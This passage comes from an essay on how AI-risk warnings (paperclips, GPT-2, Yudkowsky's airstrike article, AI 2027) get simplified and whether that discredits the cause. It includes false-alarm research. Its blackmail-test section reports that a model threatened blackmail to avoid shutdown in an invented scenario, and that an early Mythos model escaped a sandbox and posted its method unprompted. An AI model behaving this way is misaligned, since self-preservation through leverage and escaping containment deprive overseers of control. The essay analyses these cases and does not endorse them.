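Yudkowsky's complaint is only partly fair to the people who retold the story. Its two originators seem to have drawn different lessons from it, and the public learned Bostrom's. Bostrom followed his account of the programmers' mistake with the advice to "be careful about what we wish for", the lesson Yudkowsky rejects. In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), Bostrom begins his explanation with someone giving an AI "an explicit goal", such as maximising the number of paperclips. A journalist who writes that somebody told the machine to make paperclips is therefore repeating Bostrom fairly accurately.

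News reports did get other details wrong. Gulf News uses the paperclips to illustrate what Bostrom called a "false utopia", a world that seems desirable now but lacks something essential to human life. Bostrom gave that as a separate and subtler danger, and nobody would find a planet of paperclip factories desirable. The NZ Herald lists "potentially malevolent computers" among his concerns, although the paperclip example was meant to show that a machine can be dangerous without malice.

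Retellings also leave out Bostrom's remedy. In 2003, he thought the overall risk would be smallest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect them from other dangerous technologies. Omitting the call for speed may help today's campaigners.

Critics have used the story against the cause. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker argued that the scenario refutes itself because the AI would have to be both brilliant and imbecilic. In the Gulf News article, the story follows a remark by Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on an OpenAI advisory council. He called doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and thought they appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking", but he was talking about such arguments in general and may not have had paperclips in mind. In a lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) likewise found Bostrom's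 book on superintelligence "much more akin to science fiction" than to technical or philosophical analysis, but he was criticizing the book as a whole.

The change came mainly from Bostrom's own wording and a little from drift. It's hard to say how much damage it did. A paperclip apocalypse sounds absurd in every version, including the one Yudkowsky prefers, so some readers would have laughed anyway.

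### GPT-2, "too dangerous to release"

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. It was modest by later standards, needing a few attempts to produce a good sample and sometimes writing about fires burning under water. But OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", it released only a much smaller version (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

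OpenAI hedged this decision, calling it an "experiment" and adding, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous".

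In May OpenAI began what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching how people used them. It published the full model that November. By then, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms had not appeared, perhaps partly because people could already get similar models elsewhere.

Some of the early coverage was careful. TechCentral.ie's *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of ‘malicious applications’* (2019) quoted OpenAI's own phrase in the headline, though "hobbled" was a harsh word. The Guardian instead ran the headline "AI Can Write Just Like Me. Brace for the Robot Apocalypse", which RubicOnline (2026) recalled seven years later.

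Specialists disagreed about the decision. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model, without claiming to know the right answer. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* disagreed, on the grounds that fake text had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good, because others could easily copy the work, but might set a useful precedent. Some researchers dismissed the episode as a publicity stunt.

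The argument came back in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder began its comparison of the two cases by saying that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", putting the phrase in quotation marks as if OpenAI had used it. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* named GPT-2 as the last system that a major developer had judged too dangerous for the public. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, said Anthropic had judged Mythos the same way.

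"Too dangerous to release" is roughly accurate, since a company that withholds a product because people might misuse it does think, in some sense, that the product is too dangerous to release. But the phrase leaves out OpenAI's doubts, the fact that the decision was temporary, and which danger OpenAI had in mind. A model that writes convincing spam is much less dangerous than one that might bring on a robot apocalypse, and someone who has only heard the phrase can't tell which OpenAI meant. This is ordinary hedge drift, and both people who approved of the decision and people who laughed at it simplified it in this way.

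Sceptics soon used the memory of GPT-2 against Anthropic. RubicOnline asked, "But you know who else once said that their model was too dangerous?" The day after Anthropic's announcement, surprisetalk (2026) started a thread on a discussion site, where one commenter wanted someone to compile "classic OpenAI moments" and listed "GPT-2 too dangerous" first. The commenter found the companies' exaggerations funny in hindsight but tiresome to keep hearing.

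In another thread, *GPT-2* (AbuAssar, 2026), a commenter argued that OpenAI's caution had been reasonable in 2019 because nobody knew what good text generation would do to society. By 2026, the commenter said, people understood language models better, so Anthropic's claim that Mythos was dangerous was "a marketing gimmick". Someone then asked what a company could publish that people would accept as a genuine warning, and the next commenter thought that publishing one was almost impossible.

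The comparison between the two models is weak. In 2019 OpenAI was guessing what people might do with fluent text, whereas Anthropic could point to things Mythos had already done. According to The Decoder, these included finding a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which had an interest in them. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, had separately noticed that AI-written security reports were suddenly no longer junk.

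Informed people remembered GPT-2 but still judged Mythos on its merits. The developer Simon Willison thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz", but expected that the caution was justified this time. Anthropic went ahead with the restriction, and more than 50 organisations took part. The only damage that can be documented is therefore some jokes and suspicion in online forums.

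Better wording would not have prevented much of it either. Even if everyone had remembered OpenAI's announcement word for word, a sceptic in 2026 could still have replied that OpenAI held back a model, released it nine months later and saw no disaster. That objection is effective without any distortion of the warning, because it relies only on the warning having seemed not to come true.

### The TIME article and the airstrikes

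On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky (2023) thought this was far too little. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, he called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no end date and no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track every GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI, and to limit the computing power anyone could use.

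He wrote that if intelligence services learned that "a country outside the agreement" was building a large cluster of these chips, other governments should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also asked them to make clear that preventing extinction from AI mattered more than "preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger.

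Futurism quoted the airstrike passage at length, and Lifeboat Foundation apparently reposted its article as *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*. But anyone who saw only that headline would not know that Yudkowsky meant a last resort under an international agreement that did not yet exist. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had to explain to others that Yudkowsky was not calling for any particular strike now, much as someone who thinks police should be allowed to shoot a kidnapper to save a hostage isn't calling for the police to shoot people.

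The other popular retelling was Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky did rank the two that way, but the headline omits his reason. He believed that if anyone built such an AI under present conditions, every person on Earth would die, while at least some people would probably survive a nuclear war. The ranking follows from that belief, but readers who have never heard of it will think he is insane.

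Some people also wrongly took him to be proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky explained on Twitter that he meant conventional airstrikes, and that the nuclear risk was that the other country might retaliate. He wanted the warning to be explicit beforehand so that no government would be surprised into a war.

#### Softening the sentence

Yudkowsky's defenders have changed the message too, in the opposite direction. They often describe the airstrike as ordinary treaty enforcement. In the April 2026 debate *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira spoke of force against "a violator" of a treaty that countries have voted for democratically. His opponent, the engineer John Alioto, objected that Shapira was "restating his position incorrectly".

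Alioto was right. The country in Yudkowsky's sentence has not signed the agreement, and treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky later conceded that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten a country outside it, although he pointed to Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. A forum reader added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian reactor and noted that neither attack had led to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that this was much safer than bombing a data centre in Russia or China.

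#### How critics used it

The investor Marc Andreessen published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), a summary of the essay, describes the AI safety movement as an "apocalypse cult" with "extreme beliefs about airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war". This description attributes one man's proposal to the whole movement, including the many researchers who had asked for a six-month pause or had not asked for a pause at all.

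Critics returned to the article three years later, after the attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* listed it among the writings of a movement with "no logical ceiling on justified action", and asked what believers would do if petitions and new laws failed. It also acknowledged that the movement's leaders had condemned the attack and that investigators had confirmed no motive. Steven Balik, an investor who debated the subject with Shapira that week, put it more simply, accusing Yudkowsky of "calling for bombing stuff".

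The sentence seems to have put off at least one person who might have listened. A reader commenting in the newsletter Human Progress accepted that AI could be dangerous, as nuclear weapons and biotechnology had been, but objected to how quickly some leading figures had gone from "this might be risky" to demanding extraordinary measures. The reader's example was Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb data centres.

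Not all of this was spin, because Yudkowsky wrote "airstrike" deliberately. He argued afterwards that laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that a writer who proposes them ought to admit this so that others can judge whether the force is justified. Shapira and Alioto discussed whether "strong deterrent" would have been a better phrase. It would have been harder to put in a headline, but it would also have hidden the use of force he wanted readers to see. The claim that he proposed nuclear strikes distorts what he wrote, while the claim that he wanted governments to be ready to bomb data centres shortens it in a way he could have predicted.

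Many people who understood the sentence still disliked it. One forum reader, who was "genuinely frightened" of advanced AI, thought the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of catastrophe above 99 per cent, as the reader believed Yudkowsky did. But the reader's own estimate was less than 20 per cent, and at those odds the reader thought it "absolutely insane" to risk a nuclear war with China.

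#### Signs that it did little lasting harm

Forum readers disagreed at once about whether the article would damage their credibility. One expected it to alienate people who were sympathetic to AI safety but wanted to use AI to improve the world. To test this, another sent the article to four friends outside the movement. The first friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took the experts' concern seriously and favoured slowing down drastically. The second wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought and saw gaps in its argument. The friends were intelligent people who read the whole article on request, so we can learn little from their reactions about what strangers made of a headline.

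A journalist raised the article at a White House press briefing, and few careful papers on AI safety have received that kind of attention. The airstrike sentence also clearly did not end Yudkowsky's career as a public advocate. The book he wrote with Nate Soares, published two and a half years later, became a bestseller. According to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book's admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and a congressman held it up in the chamber in January 2026. The three writers are hardly neutral judges of its reception, and a list of admirers leaves out the people who stopped listening in 2023.

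### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic tested how AI models would behave in an invented situation, and some of them threatened blackmail. The people in the situation were also invented, so nobody was in danger.

In September 2026, The South First's *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* (2026), a report on Coxon's resignation, repeated earlier news that Claude "had tried to blackmail its way out of a shutdown". The report did not mention that this happened in a test, and went straight on to Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI will become better than any person at persuading people. Someone new to the subject would probably conclude that a product in ordinary use had tried to blackmail its owners.

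An invented situation can still provide real evidence. A crash test is staged, but it shows what happens when a car hits a wall. It can't show how often cars hit walls. Similarly, the blackmail test is evidence that a model can behave this way under certain conditions, but it is little evidence of how likely those conditions are in everyday use. "Claude tried to blackmail its way out of a shutdown" leaves out the conditions, which makes the behaviour seem not to depend on them.

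The Decoder left a similar detail out of its report on a later incident. It wrote that an early version of Mythos "found a way out of a secured sandbox", an isolated computer environment for testing, and then posted details of its method on public websites. RubicOnline, which was much more sceptical of Anthropic, reported that someone had asked the model to try to escape and that only the posting was unprompted.

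The change to the blackmail story looks like drift. The South First was using it to support Coxon's warning and had no reason to make the test look silly. There is no good evidence that the shortened version has reduced support for the cause. It could do so if people who had believed it later learned that the situation was invented and felt tricked. After July 2026, however, people could cite the attack on Hugging Face as an example of AI agents breaking rules outside an invented situation.

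### AI 2027

"AI 2027" is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with several colleagues in April 2025. It describes, in stages, how AI systems might take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. The story has two endings, and in one the AI kills everybody.

A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, and even a good one will almost certainly be wrong in places. Its purpose is to show readers how the parts of an argument fit together.

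People nevertheless took the title as a prediction that the decisive events would happen in 2027. The authors thought this was the most likely single year, but their median estimates, the dates by which they thought the events were as likely as not to have happened, were later. For example, a forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance to 2026, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and 10 per cent to 2029, and spread the other 45 per cent thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that nothing decisive will have happened by the end of 2027.

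Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 when "AI 2027" was published, and by late 2025 he was speaking of about 2030. He and his coauthors graded the scenario's early predictions and found that progress had been somewhat slower than in the story. Critics made fun of a forecast called "AI 2027" from people who no longer expected its main events in 2027. The team had published their real estimates, but readers had to look past the title to find them, and presumably most people who discuss a scenario have not read its supporting documents.

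The title is therefore mostly to blame. A title giving the date as probably around 2030, but possibly much sooner or later, would have been more accurate, but far fewer people would have heard of it. So far the harm amounts to mockery, and nobody has shown that it lost the authors any supporters. As of October 2026, it is also too early to call the date wrong. If 2027 passes without anything like the story, people will be able to use the title against the authors without misquoting it.

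### What the cases have in common

In all five cases the memorable part, including the paperclips, the airstrike and the year 2027, came from the people who issued the message or ran the test, not from journalists. Others mainly removed the surrounding context. They tended to drop the authors' doubts and conditions such as "if a country outside the agreement builds one" or "in an invented situation", but they usually kept the danger itself.

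None of the five cases includes a measurement of public support before and after the simplified version spread, so the evidence of harm consists of critics' remarks, and those critics might otherwise have found something else to quote. The five cases are also famous. People rarely remember careful warnings that were repeated accurately or ignored, so these examples can't show how often warnings go wrong.

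| Message | What people dropped | Form that spread | Later use against the cause | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser (2003) | In Yudkowsky's version, that nobody asked for paperclips | An AI obeys an order to make paperclips and destroys the world | Pinker argues that the scenario refutes itself | Bostrom's own wording, some drift |
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI's doubts, the kind of danger, the temporary nature of the decision | "Too dangerous to release" | Sceptics mock the restriction on Mythos in 2026 | Drift |
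| TIME article (2023) | The international ban and the last resort | He wants to bomb data centres, or use nuclear weapons | Critics call the movement a cult and link it to violence | Yudkowsky's own wording; the nuclear-strike version is a distortion |
| Blackmail test (2025) | The invented situation | Claude tried to blackmail its way out of a shutdown | No good evidence of any harm | Drift |
| AI 2027 (2025) | The authors' later medians | AI will take over in 2027 | Critics mock the title; no evidence of lost support | The title |

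## Being classed with past false alarms

Sceptics used the memory of GPT-2 against Anthropic in 2026, but other critics look much further back. They compare warnings about AI with predictions of famine, nuclear winter and drowned cities, most of which came from people who had nothing to do with AI, and conclude that the new warning will fail too. Their argument has three steps:

1. Earlier predictions that technology would soon cause a catastrophe failed.
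2. The warning about AI resembles them.
3. It therefore deserves the same disbelief.

Simplification makes it easier to class a new warning with past false alarms. A crude version of an old warning is easier to count as a failure, because it has a firm date and no conditions. A crude version of the new warning also looks more like the old ones.

### The life cycle of an apocalypse

Ben Landau-Taylor makes the most careful case in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He starts after the First World War, when many politicians and writers came to believe that the next war would destroy civilisation. Since then, he writes, people have expected the end from nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter (soot from burning cities blocking the sun), overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. Some people issued more than one of these warnings. Paul Ehrlich predicted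 mass starvation in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* and later helped organise the campaign about nuclear winter.

Landau-Taylor thinks the predictions develop in similar ways. Intellectuals describe something that really would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some then give a vivid account of how it could happen within a decade or two, and the careful ones state their assumptions. Activists, journalists and film-makers repeat the account without the assumptions. When the catastrophe hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

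He thinks the error is to conclude that something will happen soon because it is possible. His example from AI is Ajeya Cotra's long 2020 forecast of when AI will transform the world, which assumed a "relatively unrealistic" path of development because that path was simpler to analyse. He suspects that without such assumptions, there is little to support these predictions except a shared feeling among experts that the event is near.

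Landau-Taylor's conclusion is milder than his list suggests. He accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing and may end civilisation one day. He wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits and believe it only if the argument for it is complete, a standard that a well-supported warning could meet.

The political form of the argument has no such exception. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* takes its past alarms mostly from climate change and calls "AI doomerism" the same template "reproduced almost line for line". It does name some who have issued both warnings. Bill McKibben, who wrote an early book on global warming, signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which had long cited climate change when setting its Doomsday Clock, now cites AI as well. But the only AI prediction the article checks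 against data is that AI is destroying jobs, and an error there would tell us very little about whether people could control a superintelligence.

### How much ten failures prove

Suppose a critic lists ten past warnings that did not come true, each about an independent danger. If the people who issued them had each been 90 per cent sure, the chance of all ten failing would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, and the record would show that they were badly wrong. If each had claimed only a 10 per cent chance, all ten would fail about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), which is not surprising.

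Confident predictions therefore lose far more credibility than hedged ones when they fail. When people repeat a warning without its hedges, they also change the standard by which others later judge it.

Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula, gives a similar result. It estimates the chance that the next case will be a success as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). With no successes in ten cases, the estimate is 1/12, or about 8 per cent, not far below Hubinger's figure for AI of just over 10 per cent. The rule is crude because it assumes at the start that every success rate is equally likely, and a hundred failures would lower the estimate to about 1 per cent. Still, dismissing the AI warning would take either a very long list of false alarms or an argument about AI itself.

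Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every list of past extinction warnings must consist entirely of failures, however good the warnings were. This doesn't excuse failed predictions of famine or the collapse of civilisation, which survivors could have confirmed if they had come true.

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* makes the point about hedges through a story. After a quiet night, the villagers should ask whether 5 per cent was the right figure and whether it justified precautions, rather than conclude that the boy lied. But that reasoning also protects a boy who picks his numbers at random. Landau-Taylor notes that writers who speak only of possible scenarios "are never publicly proven wrong". The villagers would need about 60 quiet nights before they had good reason to doubt a nightly figure of 5 per cent, because a run that long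 would happen only about one time in twenty if the figure were right.

### "Twelve years"

In October 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published *Global Warming of 1.5 °C*. The report examined computer models of how the world might hold warming to about that level. In those models, yearly carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050.

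The IPCC's 2018 report *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* projected that warming would reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. It described damage that grows with each fraction of a degree, not a disaster in 2030. Coral reefs, for example, would mostly die at 1.5 °C and almost entirely disappear at 2 °C.

The Guardian wrote in its headline that the world had 12 years "to limit climate change catastrophe", which kept a deadline for action but dropped the particular target. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people felt that the world would end in 12 years "if we don't address climate change". She later said nobody should have taken this literally. In spring 2019 Myles Allen, a physicist who had helped write the IPCC report, objected to protesters' use of the 12-year claim.

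On 21 September 2026, a week after his first "hoax" posts about AI, Trump claimed in another post (Townhall, 2026) that the people who had said "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming" were now saying that AI would kill everyone and robots would attack. He added that the planet had been cooling and "nobody was dead".

Trump's version drops the condition that Ocasio-Cortez kept and turns a deadline for cutting emissions into a date of death. Even that version hadn't failed when he posted, because twelve years from October 2018 end in 2030. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) also points out, citing NASA, that the planet isn't cooling. His claim about "the same people" fits McKibben, but Coxon and Hubinger became known for their work on AI.

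People who wanted action on the climate did much of the simplifying here, and eight years later an opponent used the result against a warning about something else. People who issue a warning therefore can't control how others will restate it, or how others will restate different warnings that may be used against it. It is less clear that the slogan harmed AI safety. Trump was calling global warming a hoax years before the IPCC report, so he would probably have made the comparison without the slogan.

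### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular machines, which he called assemblers, that would one day build things atom by atom. Most of the book is hopeful, but he warned in a chapter on dangers that self-copying machines might spread like pollen, outcompete bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He reported that people interested in nanotechnology called this the "gray goo problem", and explained that the machines need not be grey or gooey.

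People kept using the name "grey goo" longer than they kept repeating the explanation behind it. Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, discussed grey goo in a gloomy and widely read article for Wired in 2000. Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a murderous swarm of tiny machines, in 2002. The next year, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo, though he later said he had never used the term.

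In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that a factory built from molecular machinery would not need any part that could copy itself, move about or feed on natural materials. Somebody could still build a runaway replicator, but it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to try. They wanted governments to prohibit such machines anyway, and thought new weapons were a greater danger. Drexler told the journal Nature that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

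By then the warning had probably hurt Drexler. In 2003 Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who championed other kinds of nanotechnology, accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". The historian Patrick McCray describes in *The Visioneers* how scientists and officials distanced the field from Drexler's ideas as its public funding grew.

But Smalley also objected on scientific grounds, because he thought the assemblers' fingers would be too thick and too sticky to put single atoms in place. He would have opposed Drexler even if nobody had mentioned grey goo, so we can't tell how much of Drexler's isolation the scare caused. Landau-Taylor lists grey goo among the fears that never worried the public much. An image can apparently embarrass the scientists and officials who decide what to fund without frightening many other people.

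Drexler also had more to lose than most people who issue warnings, because he wanted to develop the technology he was warning about. Grey goo made his ideas look disreputable, which hurt the research he hoped for. AI companies, by contrast, have continued to raise enormous sums while their own staff talk about extinction.

### When the warning may have worked

Some predictions fail because people act on them, and Landau-Taylor's own list includes examples. He writes that filters, treatment plants and new chemicals ended the worst industrial pollution and replaced the substances that damaged the ozone layer. He credits this to the normal operation of industry, but adds that most wealthy countries made many of the improvements compulsory. Public alarm about pollution presumably contributed to those laws.

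The year 2000 computer problem is the best-known disputed case. To save memory, programmers had often stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. A bank's program could then calculate a century of interest, or a hospital's program could miscalculate a patient's age. Some people predicted power cuts and economic collapse. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

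Many people concluded from the lack of major failures that the Y2K danger had been imaginary. The economist John Quiggin gave them a better argument by pointing out that countries and organisations that had prepared very little also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries often depended less on computers and used software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. Some faults did get through, including one in a Sheffield computer that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from Down's syndrome tests. Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that a general collapse was unlikely, but it doesn't show that a large bank could have safely left its software unrepaired.

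Nobody could make that comparison for a danger that threatens the whole world at once. If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, supporters will credit the restrictions and opponents will say there was never any danger. The Dossier fairly complains that alarmists can treat either a catastrophe or its absence as proof that they were right. People who issue warnings can partly answer this complaint by saying beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

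### Which alarms belong on the list

Critics choose which earlier alarms to compare with AI, and that choice can determine their conclusion. Landau-Taylor chose popular predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, which must all have been wrong so far, because otherwise he could not be writing about them. Somebody else might choose warnings from engineers about machines they had helped to build, such as the advice against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, given the night before it broke apart and killed seven people. A list of warnings about pandemics would have seemed much less accurate in 2019 than it did a year later.

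Critics also decide what counts as a failure. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through aerial bombing. War came seven years later, and bombers burned Dresden and Tokyo. Landau-Taylor credits people like Baldwin with foreseeing attacks on cities, but counts the prediction as false because civilisation survived. By that standard, a warning followed by tens of millions of deaths was a false alarm, though it would have been accurate enough for a government deciding in 1932 whether to prevent a war.

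Defenders can also be selective, by claiming that only the simplified version of a prediction failed. That is true of the twelve years and partly true of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which presented its forecasts of exhausted resources as the results of a model. It isn't true of *The Population Bomb*, because Ehrlich made the mistaken prediction himself. Landau-Taylor adds that the public is partly justified in ignoring the distinction, since experts are often happy to lend their names to the popular version. The atomic scientists who invented the Doomsday Clock, for example, turned their own sense of danger into an annual media event. A scenario titled "AI 2027" is open to the same criticism.

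### Do false alarms make people ignore later ones?

Psychologists call the loss of trust after failed warnings the false-alarm effect, or the "cry wolf" effect. Shlomo Breznitz tested it in the laboratory by threatening people with painful shocks and then cancelling them. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he reported in 1984 that each false alarm made the warnings less credible. Nautilus also describes Carnation, a small American town below a dam, where the siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first alarm jammed the roads as people fled. Since then, the mayor has waited at the evacuation site and nobody has come.

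*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the effect with weather forecasts. Students imagined maintaining a town's roads. On each of 60 winter nights, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salt.

The most cautious version recommended salt on 56 nights. It never missed a freeze, but 68 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. Another version recommended salt on 45 nights and missed two freezes, and 64 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. Students followed the most cautious version less, by about half a standard deviation, and trusted it less, rating their trust at 2.3 instead of 2.6 on a six-point scale. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that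 the researchers considered the effect moderate. Cutting false alarms further, to 60 per cent, made no significant difference.

Showing students the probability of a freeze alongside the advice worked better, improving their decisions and making them more willing to follow the advice. A probability is one of the first things lost when a public warning is retold, so a warning that reaches people as "AI will kill us" lacks the part that might have preserved their trust if nothing happened. However, in an earlier experiment with a similar task, students who saw about a one-in-five chance of a freeze took fewer precautions than students who saw only a temperature, although salting was worth the money at those odds.

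Evidence from real disasters is mixed. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, but it had no direct record of how people responded. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service. It also linked lower trust to a weaker response to imagined future warnings.

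Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done during recent severe weather. When one county's share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher than another's, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18 per cent lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39 per cent lower. Yet most residents believed that false alarms were rare, and their beliefs about the rate did not predict what they did. People seem unlikely to lose trust because of false alarms they haven't noticed, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result, which Trainor and colleagues themselves treated with caution.

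Four years later, however, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

Failed reassurance may also affect how worried people are. In an online experiment that Nautilus describes, people whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more on protection, even when the forecast was favorable, because they had stopped believing it. If AI companies keep promising that their systems are under control and incidents keep proving them wrong, the public may become more worried, regardless of whether earlier predictions of doom came true.

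None of these studies tested the comparison that critics of AI warnings make. A weather service issues many warnings about one familiar danger, and people learn within hours or days whether each was right. The critics, by contrast, ask the public to distrust a computer scientist because a zoologist was wrong about famine decades ago. Distrust may spread from one field to another, decades later, but the weather experiments are not evidence that it does.

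*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters because they fear looking alarmist if nothing happens. In one study, AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely but smaller one. The fear is reasonable, since even judges and lawyers thought a warning less justified when the danger had not materialised. Participants were more forgiving if the person giving the warning had said how likely the danger was.

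Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had already listed alarmism among the things that could make existential risk from AI hard to discuss. They feared that if too many concerns turned out to be unreasonable, people would see the whole subject as inflammatory. They also warned that opinion on AI could divide along party lines, as it had on climate change. Trump's post of September 2026 encouraged both reactions.

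Critch and Krueger were writing about unreasonable concerns, and a sound estimate of a 10 per cent danger is still reasonable if the harm never occurs. They also cite research suggesting that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. Fear of being classed with past false alarms can therefore make a warning too mild before anyone else repeats it.

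## Whether the simplified message discredits the cause

People who say that a crude warning backfires may mean that the public stops believing in the danger, cares more about other problems, or distrusts the people giving the warning, or that officials and experts stop taking the subject seriously. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a farmer may fully believe astronomers who say that an asteroid could hit the Earth but worry more about the price of diesel, while his government tracks asteroids regardless of his priorities.

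The last three premises of the argument about public warnings depend on these effects. People must judge the cause by the version of the warning that reaches them, they must find this version less credible than the original, and the cause must lose support for long enough to matter.

### What short messages do to belief

The most useful experiment would give one group a careful warning about extinction and another a crude version, ask both what they believe and whom they trust, and ask again a month later. The main experiments on AI instead compare a warning with no warning, or with a message on another subject.

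Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closest to testing a crude warning. In a representative American survey, they showed some participants a single sentence reporting that, according to some, AI will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity", with no probability, mechanism or remedy. Of the people who read it, 55 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of those who read no such message. If people had found the sentence ridiculous, it should have had no effect or increased support. Support was slightly lower instead, though three points is a small difference.

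Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, gave American students articles that presented AI as social progress, as a Pandora's box, a technology that might escape control, as both, or as neither. The frightening version had no discernible effect on their opinions. Only the article that combined both views had a clear effect: it made students feel more positive about AI.

Longer texts can change opinions more. In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 Americans read either a mock news article of roughly 400 words on AI's risks, a similar article on its benefits, or, as a control, only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, readers of the article on risks supported developing AI 0.67 points less than the control group did, and supported federal regulation 0.21 points more. The article on benefits raised support for development by only 0.24 points and did not change views on regulation.

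That article dealt largely with familiar worries such as surveillance and pupils who never learn to write, so the study offers little evidence about warnings of extinction. The groups may also have differed in ways other than what they read. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip and ended up with 1,330 people, while the other two had 829 and 877. People who read to the end may be easier to persuade.

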